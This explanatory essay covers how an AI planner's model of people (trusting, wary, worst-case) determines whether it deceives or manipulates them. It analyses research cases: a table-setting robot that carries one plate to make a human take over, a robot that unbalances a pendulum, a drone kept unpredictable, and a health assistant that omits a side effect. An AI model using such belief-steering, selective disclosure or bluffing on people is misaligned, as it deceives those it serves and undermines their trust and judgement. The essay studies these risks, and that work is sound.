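# How an AI planner's model of humans shapes whether it manipulates them

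## What does it mean for a planner to model a human, and when does influence become manipulation?

An AI system that works around people needs some way to predict what they will do. A self-driving car has to anticipate other drivers, a household robot the person reaching for the mug it holds out, and a chatbot how the reader will take its answer. Researchers call the system's way of predicting people a human model. In game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on several players, the usual term is opponent model, where an "opponent" is any other player, friendly or not.

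A machine's prediction of what a person will do affects how it acts, including whether it acts honestly. Sometimes the action that best serves the machine's goal works by leaving the person with a false belief or exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. Whether the machine chooses that action depends partly on its goal and partly on its prediction, and a designer can change either one without changing the other. Researchers in game theory, robotics and, more recently, language models have studied this subject using different terms.

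### How a planner takes a person into account

A planner chooses actions by predicting their consequences and picking those that score best on its objective. It starts from a state, which for a car on a motorway would be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It has a set of possible actions, such as steering and braking, and a rule for how each one changes the state. Its objective, usually a reward function, gives every state a number. The planner adds up the reward each sequence of actions would bring and carries out the sequence with the highest total.

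Another driver complicates this, because she watches the car and reacts to it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, write the usual solution in a form that simplifies to one line:

a* = argmax R(s, a, g(s, a))

Here s is the current state, a is a sequence of machine actions, and g is the machine's model of the human, so g(s, a) is the human's predicted response. R is the machine's total reward, which represents its objective, and "argmax" picks the a that makes R largest. The chosen sequence a* is a best response to g, meaning that it gives the highest reward if the human acts as g predicts.

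The machine's action appears twice in that line because it affects the reward both directly and through her reply. The planner cannot turn her steering wheel, but it can pick an action whose predicted reply is convenient. If g returned the same reply whatever the machine did, the planner would be treating the driver as a moving obstacle. According to *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), some cars that treat people this way never manage to merge, and others get stuck at four-way stops.

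Suppose a self-driving car is nearing the end of a slip road as a human driver approaches in the lane it needs to join. It can merge now or wait. Waiting scores 0. Merging scores 10 if she slows down to let it in, and −40 if she doesn't and both cars have to brake hard. The car should merge if the chance that she yields is above 80%, and otherwise wait. Its prediction about her can therefore change its choice even when the road and the objective stay the same.

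Dragan and her collaborators built a car along these lines. It modeled the human driver as someone who takes the car's plan as given and responds in the way that is best for her, according to a reward function the researchers had already learned from data. In a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward around people than one that treated them as obstacles. But *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that cars planning this way were becoming more aggressive. It proposed keeping the car's prediction of the other driver and adding a penalty to the car's objective for leaving her worse off than she would have been under the best alternative.

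A prediction can also go out of date. Sagheb and colleagues gave a simulated car the goal of slowing human drivers down, and had 45 people online and 10 people at a steering wheel meet it 36 times each. The car's human model was fixed, so it expected the same reply every time. At first drivers gave way. By the end the online participants passed the car more often, and the people at the wheel made more progress along the road. (Online behaviour at the roundabout hardly changed, but few people had yielded there to begin with.)

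### Three questions about the person

"Adversary", "error-prone human" and "partner" are closer to answers to different questions than to rival answers to one. A planner needs answers to all of those questions before it can predict anything.

One part of modeling a human is representing what she wants. Dragan's simplest model assumes that the human and the robot have the same reward function and that both know it. The robot then plans for both of them, as if it controlled her actions as well as its own. People never follow such a plan exactly, but it works tolerably if the robot keeps revising it. In an online experiment with 234 participants solving route-finding puzzles, teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each human move. In an assistance game, the human and the machine also share a reward function, but only the human knows it at the start. Goals can also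 be separate, as with drivers who have their own destinations, or opposed, as in chess.

The planner's model also has to cover how well she chooses, given what she wants. She might choose perfectly, or she might choose greedily, as in a handover task that Dragan describes, where people tend to grab an object in whatever way is comfortable now, even if they then have to twist an arm to put it down. The robot shares the person's goal and models her as short-sighted, so it holds the object at an angle where the comfortable grip also works for putting it down. The most pessimistic option is the worst-case model, in which she does whatever is worst for the planner. A perfect player with opposed goals would do the same, so people tend to confuse pessimism about a person's choices with a belief that she is hostile, but a planner can prepare for the worst without assuming anything about her motives.

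The last question is what the human believes about the machine. People draw conclusions from what a robot does. Dragan describes a robot arm that swings wide to the right on its way to the right-hand of two bottles, so that a watcher can tell sooner which one it is reaching for. This works on a trusting human, who takes the machine's actions and reports at face value. A wary human knows that the machine may be choosing its actions to influence her, so she discounts them.

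| Human model | What she wants | How well she chooses | What she believes about the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Treated as opposed | As badly as possible for the planner | Left open |
| Noisy-rational | Left open; often a separate goal | Better options more often, with errors | Left open |
| Cooperative partner | The same as the machine | Often perfectly, sometimes short-sightedly | That they share a goal |
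| Trusting | Left open | Left open | That its signals mean what they seem to mean |
| Wary | Left open | Left open | That its signals may be attempts to influence her |

The gaps in the table matter because the best plan may depend on how they are filled. For example, someone who says that a machine should "treat people as partners" specifies that people share its goal, but not how far they trust the machine or how often they make mistakes.

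### The noisy-rational formula

Most planners that allow for human error use the same formula. Bobu and Scobee (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace it to econometrics, where it describes people choosing among separate options. It makes the probability of an option a proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

V(a) is the option's value to her, which may differ from its value to the planner. Dividing each exponential by the sum over all the options gives the probabilities. β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. Roboticists also call β the rationality coefficient or the "inverse temperature", as in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). The terms "inverse temperature" and "Boltzmann model" both come from physics.

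Go back to the slip road. Say that yielding is worth 1 to the driver and holding her speed is worth 0.

- With β = 1, the chance that she yields is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. Merging then has an expected score of 0.731 × 10 − 0.269 × 40, which is about −3.4. The car waits.
- With β = 5, the chance is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰) = 148.4 / 149.4, or about 99.3%. Merging scores about 9.7, and the car pulls out.

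The car switches to pushing in when β reaches about 1.39, where the chance of her yielding reaches 80%. Her preferences and the car's objective are the same in both calculations, so the difference in the car's choice comes only from β, which describes how reliably she acts on her preferences. She also errs less when more is at stake. If yielding were worth 3 to her instead of 1, she would yield about 95% of the time even at β = 1.

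Bobu and Scobee object that the formula was meant for distinct options, whereas human movements vary continuously, and that it considers how rewarding movements are but not how similar they are. Splitting "hold her speed" into two nearly identical movements, each worth 0, lowers the predicted chance of yielding at β = 1 from 73% to 58%, though nothing about the driver has changed. Their own model accounts for the distance between movements and explained people's behaviour better in a user study. The older formula is still in use. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests keeping it for deliberate decisions and mixing in some probability that the person is acting out of habit.

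### Influence, persuasion, deception, manipulation

Influence is the broadest of these terms. Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's behaviour influential if it earns the robot more reward than its original behaviour would have and causes the human to act differently. The merging car and the robot that holds out a mug at a helpful angle both meet this definition, which does not depend on whether the robot is honest.

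Beyond that point, the terms are disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion by honest argument, but adds that researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as separate. On its account, influence is manipulation only if the person doesn't know about it. If she knows, it is persuasion when she goes along with it and coercion when she does not.

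Deception has the most exact definition of the four, proposed in 2023 by the computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors and restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023). One player deceives another about a claim if the deceiver intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the claim although it is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. These terms are all defined by behaviour. A player believes a claim if she acts as though she had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently had she seen that it was false. Intention has a similar test, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains with a gardener. Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

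Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows its type. It either stands its ground or retreats. The attacker sees which it does and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreating. Suppose the attacker strikes only when she sees a retreat. A weak defender then gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for standing its ground, so it bluffs. The attacker has no reason to change her policy, because nine times out of ten the defender she faces is strong.

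All three conditions hold for the weak defender. The attacker acts as if the defender were strong, the defender is not strong, and the defender knows this. The bluff is also intentional, because if the attacker were certain to hold off anyway, a weak defender would do better to retreat and collect all 3 points. No one in this game makes any statement, true or false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) points out that a machine can deceive through true statements or omission, so checking its output for false sentences will miss much of the deception.

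Some researchers prefer to define deception without reference to intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a large survey, counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief inconsistent with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. For a planner, definitions that require intention and those that don't will usually give the same result, because a planner chooses signals for their effects.

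Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues describe four ingredients that a definition might use, and a problem with each, but they don't offer a single definition. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it gets in training. This can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters prefer. But a system may never act on an incentive. *Intent* is present if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective. A definition without intent would count random accidents as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It is unclear whether she would have to know how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or only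 that it is there. *Harm* requires a view about which changes in a person are bad for her, and people will disagree about that.

A planner in the strict sense meets the criteria of incentive and intent almost automatically, because any influence its plan relies on raises its score, and it chose the plan for that reason. These criteria are therefore poor at separating good conduct from bad. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender system aims to keep its user watching. It can show her what she likes or something addictive. She keeps watching either way, and the system's intention is the same. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses maths exercises, which sets out to change what pupils believe and would be useless if it didn't. Telling manipulation from teaching therefore depends on covertness and harm, which are both facts about the person.

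Covertness is the better test of when influence becomes manipulation, though not a perfect one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts it as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Influence can work without being hidden, since a gambler may know exactly how a slot machine keeps her playing and still not stop.

Akbulut and colleagues instead define manipulation by its process: it bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They always count this as a harm in itself (process harm), whether or not the person ends up worse off (outcome harm). They measured the two separately in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. In one condition they told the model to use manipulative techniques,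 and in another they gave it only a hidden goal. The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed them. This is a good reason not to use either measurement as a stand-in for the other.

### A true statement, chosen for her own good

These accounts disagree about a machine that says only true things and aims to help. Suppose a health assistant's only objective is a patient's long-term health, and the patient is deciding whether to take a blood-pressure tablet. The assistant's model of her predicts that she will take it if she hears that it lowers her risk of a stroke, but will refuse if she also hears that it gives some people a mild cough. So the assistant tells her about the stroke risk and leaves out the cough. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan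 and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of personal assistants, because selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

By the causal definition, this is deception if she now acts as though the tablet had no side effects. That belief is false, the assistant doesn't share it, and she would have refused the tablet had she known about the cough. The omission also meets the definition's test for intention. If she had been certain to take the tablet anyway, telling her everything would have been just as good for the assistant, so it left out the cough to get her to take it. An assistant that left out the cough only to save her time would not meet the test, because it would still prefer the shorter answer. The definition makes no exception for kind motives. The omission also counts as deception if we drop intention, as the *AI Deception* survey does,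 because the assistant's objective is her health, so whatever benefits her counts as a gain for the assistant as sender.

Carroll and colleagues' ingredients give a less settled answer. Incentive, intent and covertness are all present, but harm is doubtful because she avoids a stroke. They discuss a comparable case in which organ-donor forms register people unless they opt out, which greatly increases registrations through inertia. They leave open whether this is beneficial manipulation or is harmful because it bypasses deliberation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates the question of whether something is manipulation from the later question of whether it is wrong. But it tests for manipulation by looking for a hidden objective, which the assistant doesn't have. She knows that its goal is her health, but not how it picks its facts.

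Akbulut and colleagues would probably call this process harm without outcome harm. A defender of the assistant could reply that she would have overreacted to the cough, so hiding it protected her judgement from a bias. But this defence depends on the assistant being right about what is good for her and how she reasons, and full disclosure would have let her check both. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues can't show how much effect selecting the facts has on its own, because the control group also saw one-sided information, on printed-style cards instead of in a conversation.

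Suppose instead that, before asking, she tells the assistant to leave out minor side effects because she knows she will talk herself out of taking the tablet. The assistant gives exactly the same answer. She no longer takes its silence to mean that there are no side effects, so she has no false belief and is not deceived. The influence is no longer covert either, and Carroll and colleagues allow that a person can consent to being influenced. The assistant's objective and the facts about the tablet are unchanged. The difference is in what she believes about the assistant, which is the last column of the table.

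## Can a robot with a fixed goal be honest or misleading depending only on how it models the human?

In the tablet example, the same answer from the assistant stopped being deceptive once the patient's beliefs about the assistant changed. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) instead varied the robot's model of the human. They kept the robot's objective fixed and worked out the best plan under each model.

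The setting is a game in which a robot and a human act at the same time in every round, and each has its own reward. In the examples, a number θr sets how much the robot dislikes effort, and θh does the same for the human. The robot knows both numbers, while the human starts with only her own and a prior over θr (how likely each value is before the game starts). She learns more about θr by watching what the robot does.

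### Four models of the same person

The robot's best plan depends on what it expects her to know and how it expects her to learn. Losey and Sadigh compare four versions:

- The Nash robot acts as if she already knows θr. Each player then makes a best response to the other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.
- The optimistic robot acts as if it can teach her any value of θr, true or not. It picks the value that would lead her to do what suits it best.
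- The Bayesian robot expects a wary human. She is unsure of θr and revises her belief as she watches, but she knows that the robot chooses its actions with her belief in mind.
- The trusting-model robot expects someone who also revises her belief as she watches, but who thinks she is watching a Nash robot. It doesn't occur to her that an action might be meant to teach her something.

The wary human and the trusting human can start with the same prior and update it by the same rule. They differ only in what kind of robot they think they are dealing with.

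Losey and Sadigh call the Nash robot "conservative" because it never tries to exploit what the human doesn't know. The robot assumes that she is well informed and pursues her own reward, so "conservative" here doesn't mean that it plans for the worst case.

### Carrying plates

The main example is about setting a table. In each of two rounds, the robot and the human can each bring zero, one or two plates. Both get 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it. Each also pays a personal cost of θ times the square of the number of plates carried in a round, so two plates cost four times as much as one. A prohibitive penalty stops them from carrying in the same round. (A worst-case planner would never lift a plate here, because the human might reach for one at the same moment.)

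With one round left, a player who carries u plates gains u − θu², which is 0 for no plates, 1 − θ for one plate and 2 − 4θ for two. Two plates beat one when 2 − 4θ > 1 − θ, or θ < 1/3, and one plate beats none when θ < 1. An honest robot therefore brings two plates if its θ is below 1/3, one if it is between 1/3 and 1, and none if it is above 1.

Losey and Sadigh set θr = 0.2 and θh = 0.25. Both are below 1/3, so either player would carry two plates if the other did not, and Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the work in such cases. The Nash robot brings two plates in each round. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the human, who carries no plates, scores 4.

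The robot can do better against a trusting human by bringing only one plate in the first round. She infers from this that θr is between 1/3 and 1, so she carries two plates in the second round while the robot rests. Three plates reach the table instead of four. The robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and she scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the robot gains 0.4 points and she loses 2.

| Human model | Her prior | Robot's plates | Her plates | Her average estimate of θr | Robot's reward | Her reward |
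|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Not needed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.2 (known) | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | Not needed | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | Above 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayesian (wary) | Uniform | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.57 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | Uniform | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Bayesian (wary) | Boltzmann | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | Boltzmann | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |

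Bringing a single plate meets the causal definition of deception from the previous section. The trusting human acts on a false belief about θr that the robot doesn't share. The robot also intends this effect, because if she were certain to carry two plates in the second round anyway, it would do better to bring two in the first and score 3.2. The optimistic robot brings nothing, but only because it assumes it can give her any belief regardless of how it acts, while the trusting-model robot has to choose an action that will convince her.

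The example is more fragile than it appears in the table. In the second round, she gains 2 − 1 = 1 point by carrying two plates, and also 1 point by leaving the job to a robot that would bring one plate. She is indifferent, so the result depends on the convention that she takes over once she believes that θr is above 1/3.

### Why being wary is not always enough

The wary human gets the honest outcome under the Boltzmann prior, but under the uniform prior she ends up carrying plates, as the trusting human does. A robot that carries two plates in both rounds scores 4 − 8θ, while one that brings a single plate and then gets her to take over scores 3 − θ. The second score is higher whenever θ is above 1/7. The wary human knows this, so when she sees one plate she concludes only that θr is between 1/7 and 1.

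The uniform prior makes every value from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, so her average estimate is halfway between 1/7 and 1, or about 0.57. The trusting human's is 0.67, and both are well above 1/3. Bluffing robots, with θ between 1/7 and 1/3, make up only two ninths of those that would bring one plate. She is therefore right to believe that a one-plate robot probably finds carrying burdensome, and the robot with θr = 0.2 benefits from being mistaken for one that does. The bluffing defender in the previous section benefited from similar odds.

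The Boltzmann prior puts most of its weight on low values of θr. It has the same exponential shape as the noisy-rational formula, but it describes how common different robots are, not how humans err. If it falls off as e^(−θ/0.1), which reproduces the trusting human's estimate of 0.43, about 85% of the robots that could gain from bringing one plate would be bluffing. The wary human therefore no longer concludes from a single plate that θr is above 1/3. She leaves the carrying to the robot, which has nothing to gain by holding back and brings two plates each time. The trusting human has the same prior but never considers that the robot might be bluffing, so the trick still works on her.

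The clearest example uses the Boltzmann prior. The two robots have the same objective and face a human with the same preferences and starting belief, but one brings all the plates and the other misleads her. They differ only in whether they model her as wary or trusting.

In the table, the human always behaves as the robot predicts, but the robot could be wrong about her. If it mistakes a trusting human for a wary one, it brings two plates each round, and she gets her 4 points. If it mistakes a wary human for a trusting one, it brings one plate and leaves the second round to her, but she isn't convinced and carries nothing. With only one plate delivered, the robot scores 0.8 and she scores 1. Whether the robot tries to mislead her therefore depends on how trusting it thinks she is, and her actual trust only determines whether the attempt succeeds.

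A person can be influenced even when they know exactly what the other side wants. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) explains this with a standard example from economics. A prosecutor wants a conviction, a judge wants the right verdict, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor commits in advance to an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge knows all of this. The investigation reports guilt in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, so convicting them is just as good for her as acquitting them. If she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour, she convicts 60% of all defendants, twice as many as are guilty.

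Peng and colleagues apply this to a car that nudges forward at an intersection to make a human driver wait. With the settings in their simulation, the car always nudges when it is about to go and nudges about 22% of the time when it is about to stop. They consider this transparent because the car announces its policy beforehand. Unlike with the plate robot, the driver's beliefs are right on average if she understands the policy, but she can still be wrong about the car in front of her. They also show that no policy can persuade a driver who gives the signal too little weight. They tested the idea only on simulated drivers.

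### Her belief as something the robot can steer

To plan for a trusting human, Losey and Sadigh add her objective and her current belief about θr to the planner's state, which also includes the number of plates on the table. The robot first works out what a Nash robot would do for each possible θr. It then weights those possibilities by her belief to find the action that would be best for her, and predicts that she will take it. Finally, it predicts how her belief will change when she sees its next move, and repeats the process for the following round.

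This turns a two-player game into a Markov decision process, the standard form of a planning problem with a single decision-maker. Her belief becomes a quantity that the robot can change through its actions, just as it can change the number of plates. Engineers call such a system underactuated because the controls move some parts directly and others only indirectly, through those parts. Here, the robot can put down a plate directly, but it can change her belief only through what she concludes from that action.

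A robot that models a person as open to influence can also use that influence to correct her beliefs. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to teaching. The human in its model has a mistaken picture of how a robot arm moves, for example because she underestimates its inertia. She doesn't take the robot's possible actions into account when she plans, so she isn't wary either. The robot learns from earlier data how such pictures change with experience, then chooses actions that bring hers closer to reality. In a user study, this helped people learn to operate a real arm.

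A robot may also learn to steer someone without explicitly modelling her beliefs. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, trained a robot arm to play air hockey against another arm that changed its aim after each round to avoid where its last shot was blocked. The learner summarised the opponent's strategy as a short list of numbers and predicted how it would change between rounds. It got no bonus for influencing the opponent, but because its training rewarded good results over many rounds, it learned to block in ways that drew the next shot to where it could defend best. The opponent was a robot with a simple rule, so this doesn't show how well the method would work on people, but it does show that leaving beliefs out of a planner doesn't guarantee that it won't exploit how others react.

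### Pushing a table

Losey and Sadigh next simulated a robot and a human pushing a table along a line towards a goal. Each aimed to have the table at the goal after ten seconds while limiting its own effort. The simulated human kept a single best guess of θr and adjusted it whenever the robot's push differed from a Nash robot's.

The Nash and optimistic robots always pushed the table towards the goal. The robot that modelled the human as trusting first pulled it away. This wasted effort at first, but it convinced her that the robot put a high value on its own effort, so she took over. This robot had a lower total cost than either alternative at every learning rate tested. Her cost was lower too. The faster she learned, the less the robot needed to pull backwards.

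The starting conditions help explain why misleading the human saved her effort. The robot's true θr averaged 5, while her first guess was between 0.05 and 0.15. She was underestimating the robot's dislike of effort by a factor of about fifty, so raising her guess was at first a correction. Losey and Sadigh describe the pull as misleading because it also suggested, falsely, that the robot was uninterested in the goal. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a robot with this human model will sacrifice progress to change someone's mind, but weaker evidence that deceiving people can benefit them, because much of what she learned may have been true.

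The method also failed when the simulated people didn't learn as assumed. Some never changed their guess, and others expected the robot's latest push to continue for several more steps. Pulling the table backwards was then often wasted effort, and the trusting-model robot could do worse than both others. That robot did better when it assumed that people learned quickly, because it then put less effort into signalling. Losey and Sadigh recommend starting from that assumption when a robot is unsure how trusting someone is. The simulation did not include a wary human, so it can't show whether the pull would have misled one.

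### Ten people and a pendulum

In the user study, 10 volunteers aged 18 to 29 used a keyboard to move a cart on a screen and keep a pole balanced on it, while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. Each person did five trials with a Nash robot, which always pushed to steady the pole, and five with a "Trust" robot, which began by unbalancing it. Half of them started with the Trust robot.

People spent significantly more time actively controlling the cart with the Trust robot than with the Nash robot, and the pole stayed upright for significantly less time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot shared their goal of keeping the pole upright fell from 5.60 with the Nash robot to 3.45 with the Trust robot, while their agreement that they had adapted to the robot rose from 3.75 to 5.1. But their confidence that they understood what the robot was trying to do did not differ significantly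 (5.45 and 5.05).

Losey and Sadigh's conclusion that the Trust robot successfully misled people is partly right. The robot's objective included keeping the pole upright, and people came to doubt this. But the objective also rewarded getting the user involved, so people who agreed that the robot "had a different objective than I did" were correct. The 3.45 score combines answers to that statement with answers about the pole.

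The study has two larger limits besides its tiny sample. First, Losey and Sadigh wrote the unbalancing move by hand, as a rule to push the wrong way at the start. The experiment therefore shows how people react to that kind of move, and only the plate example and the simulation show a planner choosing one. Second, the behavior depends on the reward for involvement. The pole was upright less often, so a robot rewarded only for balance would have had no reason to make the move. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a reward for involvement could be useful in rehabilitation, where too much help can stop a patient from making an effort, but it gives the robot a motive that doesn't come from its model of the human.

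### What the robot's goal contributes

In the plate example, modeling her as trusting lets the robot mislead her, but it gains from doing so because its objective ignores the effort she spends carrying plates. Suppose we change the objective so that it also subtracts her effort. The robot still scores 2.4 for carrying two plates in both rounds, but it now scores 3 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.8 for bringing one plate and letting her carry two. It therefore brings all the plates, even if it models her as completely trusting.

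But a shared goal doesn't always make a robot informative. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies teams in which the robot and the human get the same reward, but only the robot knows how capable it is. It finds that the robot's best plan can be to hide its capability when there is little time or when people learn slowly, because a demonstration uses up moves that the team needs for the task. In studies with 43 participants, people scored higher in short tasks when the robot hid its capability. The plate robot, by contrast, creates a false belief that leaves her worse off.

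### What changes when people catch on

Losey and Sadigh's trusting human learns about the robot's objective, but she never learns that it is trying to influence her. Sagheb and colleagues list Losey and Sadigh's method among those that use a fixed model of the human, as did the car that drivers gradually stopped yielding to. In a later experiment, Sagheb and colleagues rewarded a drone for keeping people unsure of what it was trying to do. Eleven people crossed paths with this drone 25 times and with an ordinary one 25 times. The rewarded drone sometimes gave way early and sometimes late, and it spent significantly less time backing up for people than the ordinary one did. It kept its influence by preventing people from forming an accurate belief about its goal, without needing them to hold any particular false one.

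Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tested how a car's influence over another driver affects that driver's trust. Their car tracks the other driver's changing belief about whether it will yield. Thirty people at a steering wheel met each of three versions 20 times. The first was clear about its intentions and accommodating, and people increasingly took advantage of it. The second was unpredictable and got people to yield, but its median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the first. The third switched between the two approaches. It held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable car and had a median trust rating of 3. In a simulation from the same paper, drivers made as much progress against an assertive but predictable car as against the accommodating one, which suggests that the influence came from uncertainty rather than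 assertiveness.

People may also be able to protect themselves without working out what the robot is planning. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated players who can't represent an opponent that reasons about their beliefs. Such a player can still check whether its opponent behaves like any of the opponents it does know about. If not, the player stops relying on its predictions and turns defensive, for instance by rejecting offers even when this lowers its own reward. This led to more equal outcomes in the two games tested. A clever opponent can plan around the check, but it can't exploit the other player as much.

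A check like this would help more against some of Losey and Sadigh's robots than others. In the table simulation, a Nash robot only pushes towards the goal, so a trusting human who saw the table move backwards would have good reason to suspect a problem. In the kitchen example, however, the robot brings one plate, exactly as an honest robot with a higher θr would have done, so the human has nothing to notice.

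## Does planning against a worst-case human encourage deception or prevent it?

Planning for the worst from people doesn't always prevent deception, since poker programs plan this way and still bluff. But it does remove the plate robot's reason for misleading people. That robot predicted that a misled person would do more of the carrying, and a planner that expects the worst can't count on such help.

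The question is confusing partly because "adversary" has two meanings. Robot engineers usually use it to describe a safety margin, meaning that the robot should stay safe whatever the person does. In game theory, it means that the players' goals are opposed, so one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). The same mathematics covers both, but a machine has a reason to deceive only when it has information that the other player lacks.

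### Minimax planning

A minimax planner scores each action by the worst result the other player could bring about, and picks the action whose worst result is best. In the notation used earlier:

a* = argmax min R(s, a, h)

Here "min" runs over every human reply h that the designer allows for. The formula contains no prediction of which reply is likely.

For the car on the slip road, merging scores −40 in the worst case and waiting scores 0, so the minimax car waits. It would still wait if 999 in 1,000 drivers gave way.

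Now suppose the car could raise the chance of her yielding from 73% to 99% by edging forward. That would make merging worthwhile for a car that plans with probabilities. For the minimax car, the worst case of merging is still −40, so edging forward gains it nothing. Influence usually works by making a convenient reply more likely, but likelihood doesn't affect this planner's choice. It could benefit only if its behaviour removed the bad reply from the allowed set.

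### Safety margins in robotics

The most developed form of this idea in robotics is reachability analysis. The designer lists the failures, such as collisions. The computer then works backwards to find every state from which a failure could become unavoidable, and the robot has to stay out of those states as well. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a car approaching stationary traffic. Accelerating doesn't cause a collision immediately, but it may leave the car unable to stop. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop, so it is already in an unsafe state if the traffic is 39 metres away.

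When a person is involved, the calculation becomes a game. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, give the standard equation, which looks like this if we leave out the robot's destination and random disturbances:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max min V(x′) }

The margin g(x) measures how far state x is from failure and is negative once a failure has happened. The robot picks its control to make the value of the next state, x′, as large as possible ("max"), and the human picks hers to make it as small as possible ("min"). V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur if both act this way. The robot is safe as long as V(x) is not negative.

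Bajcsy and Fisac call this person a "virtual" adversary because she is used to test the plan, not to predict anyone's behaviour. Designers also limit what she can do. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, they limit each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack.

### The price of caution

A robot that guards against everything a person might do may hardly move. Hu and colleagues simulated a car approaching someone in the road who might be a pedestrian or might be riding a Segway. The pedestrian could move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and the Segway rider at up to 8, but in one direction only. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of a simple version of the problem, and 1,000 trials of a fuller version with each of several kinds of simulated human. The figures below for the fuller version are from the trials with a human who heads for a goal with some error.

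| What the car guards against | Failures (simple) | Average time (simple) | Failures (full) | Unfinished runs, including failures (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the likelier type | 11% | 4.49 s | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Both types, always | 0% | 6.27 s | 5.2% | 54.5% |
| Any type it still finds plausible (Deception Game) | 0% | 4.73 s | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The car that always guarded against both types failed to finish more than half of its runs in the full version, mostly because it ran out of time. (It also had some collisions or left the road, because the full problem is too large to solve exactly and Hu and colleagues used an approximation.)

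Their own method lets the car learn the human's type. The car stops guarding against a type once that type's probability falls below a threshold, but it plans for the possibility that the probability will rise again. The "deception" in the name is the human's. She knows her type and the car does not, so the worst-case human mixes the two styles of movement to hide it. In one run, the car steered left and the human's response revealed that she was a pedestrian, so the car could safely pass in front of her. The car influenced her in the sense used earlier, but it did so to find out her true type, and the influence didn't depend on her believing anything false.

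Learning also makes the car easier to fool. Hu and colleagues tested it against an adversary who could act like a type the car had already discounted. The learning car failed in 36.4% of those runs, compared with 8.1% for the car that always guarded against both types.

### What a safety margin leaves open

Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend this approach to chatbots. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to put a bowl in the microwave, the worst case is that the child uses a metal one, so the chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl. They argue that worst-case predictions are harder to exploit for manipulation because the planner considers every plausible reaction, however likely each one is. The slip-road example supports their argument, but the protection has two gaps.

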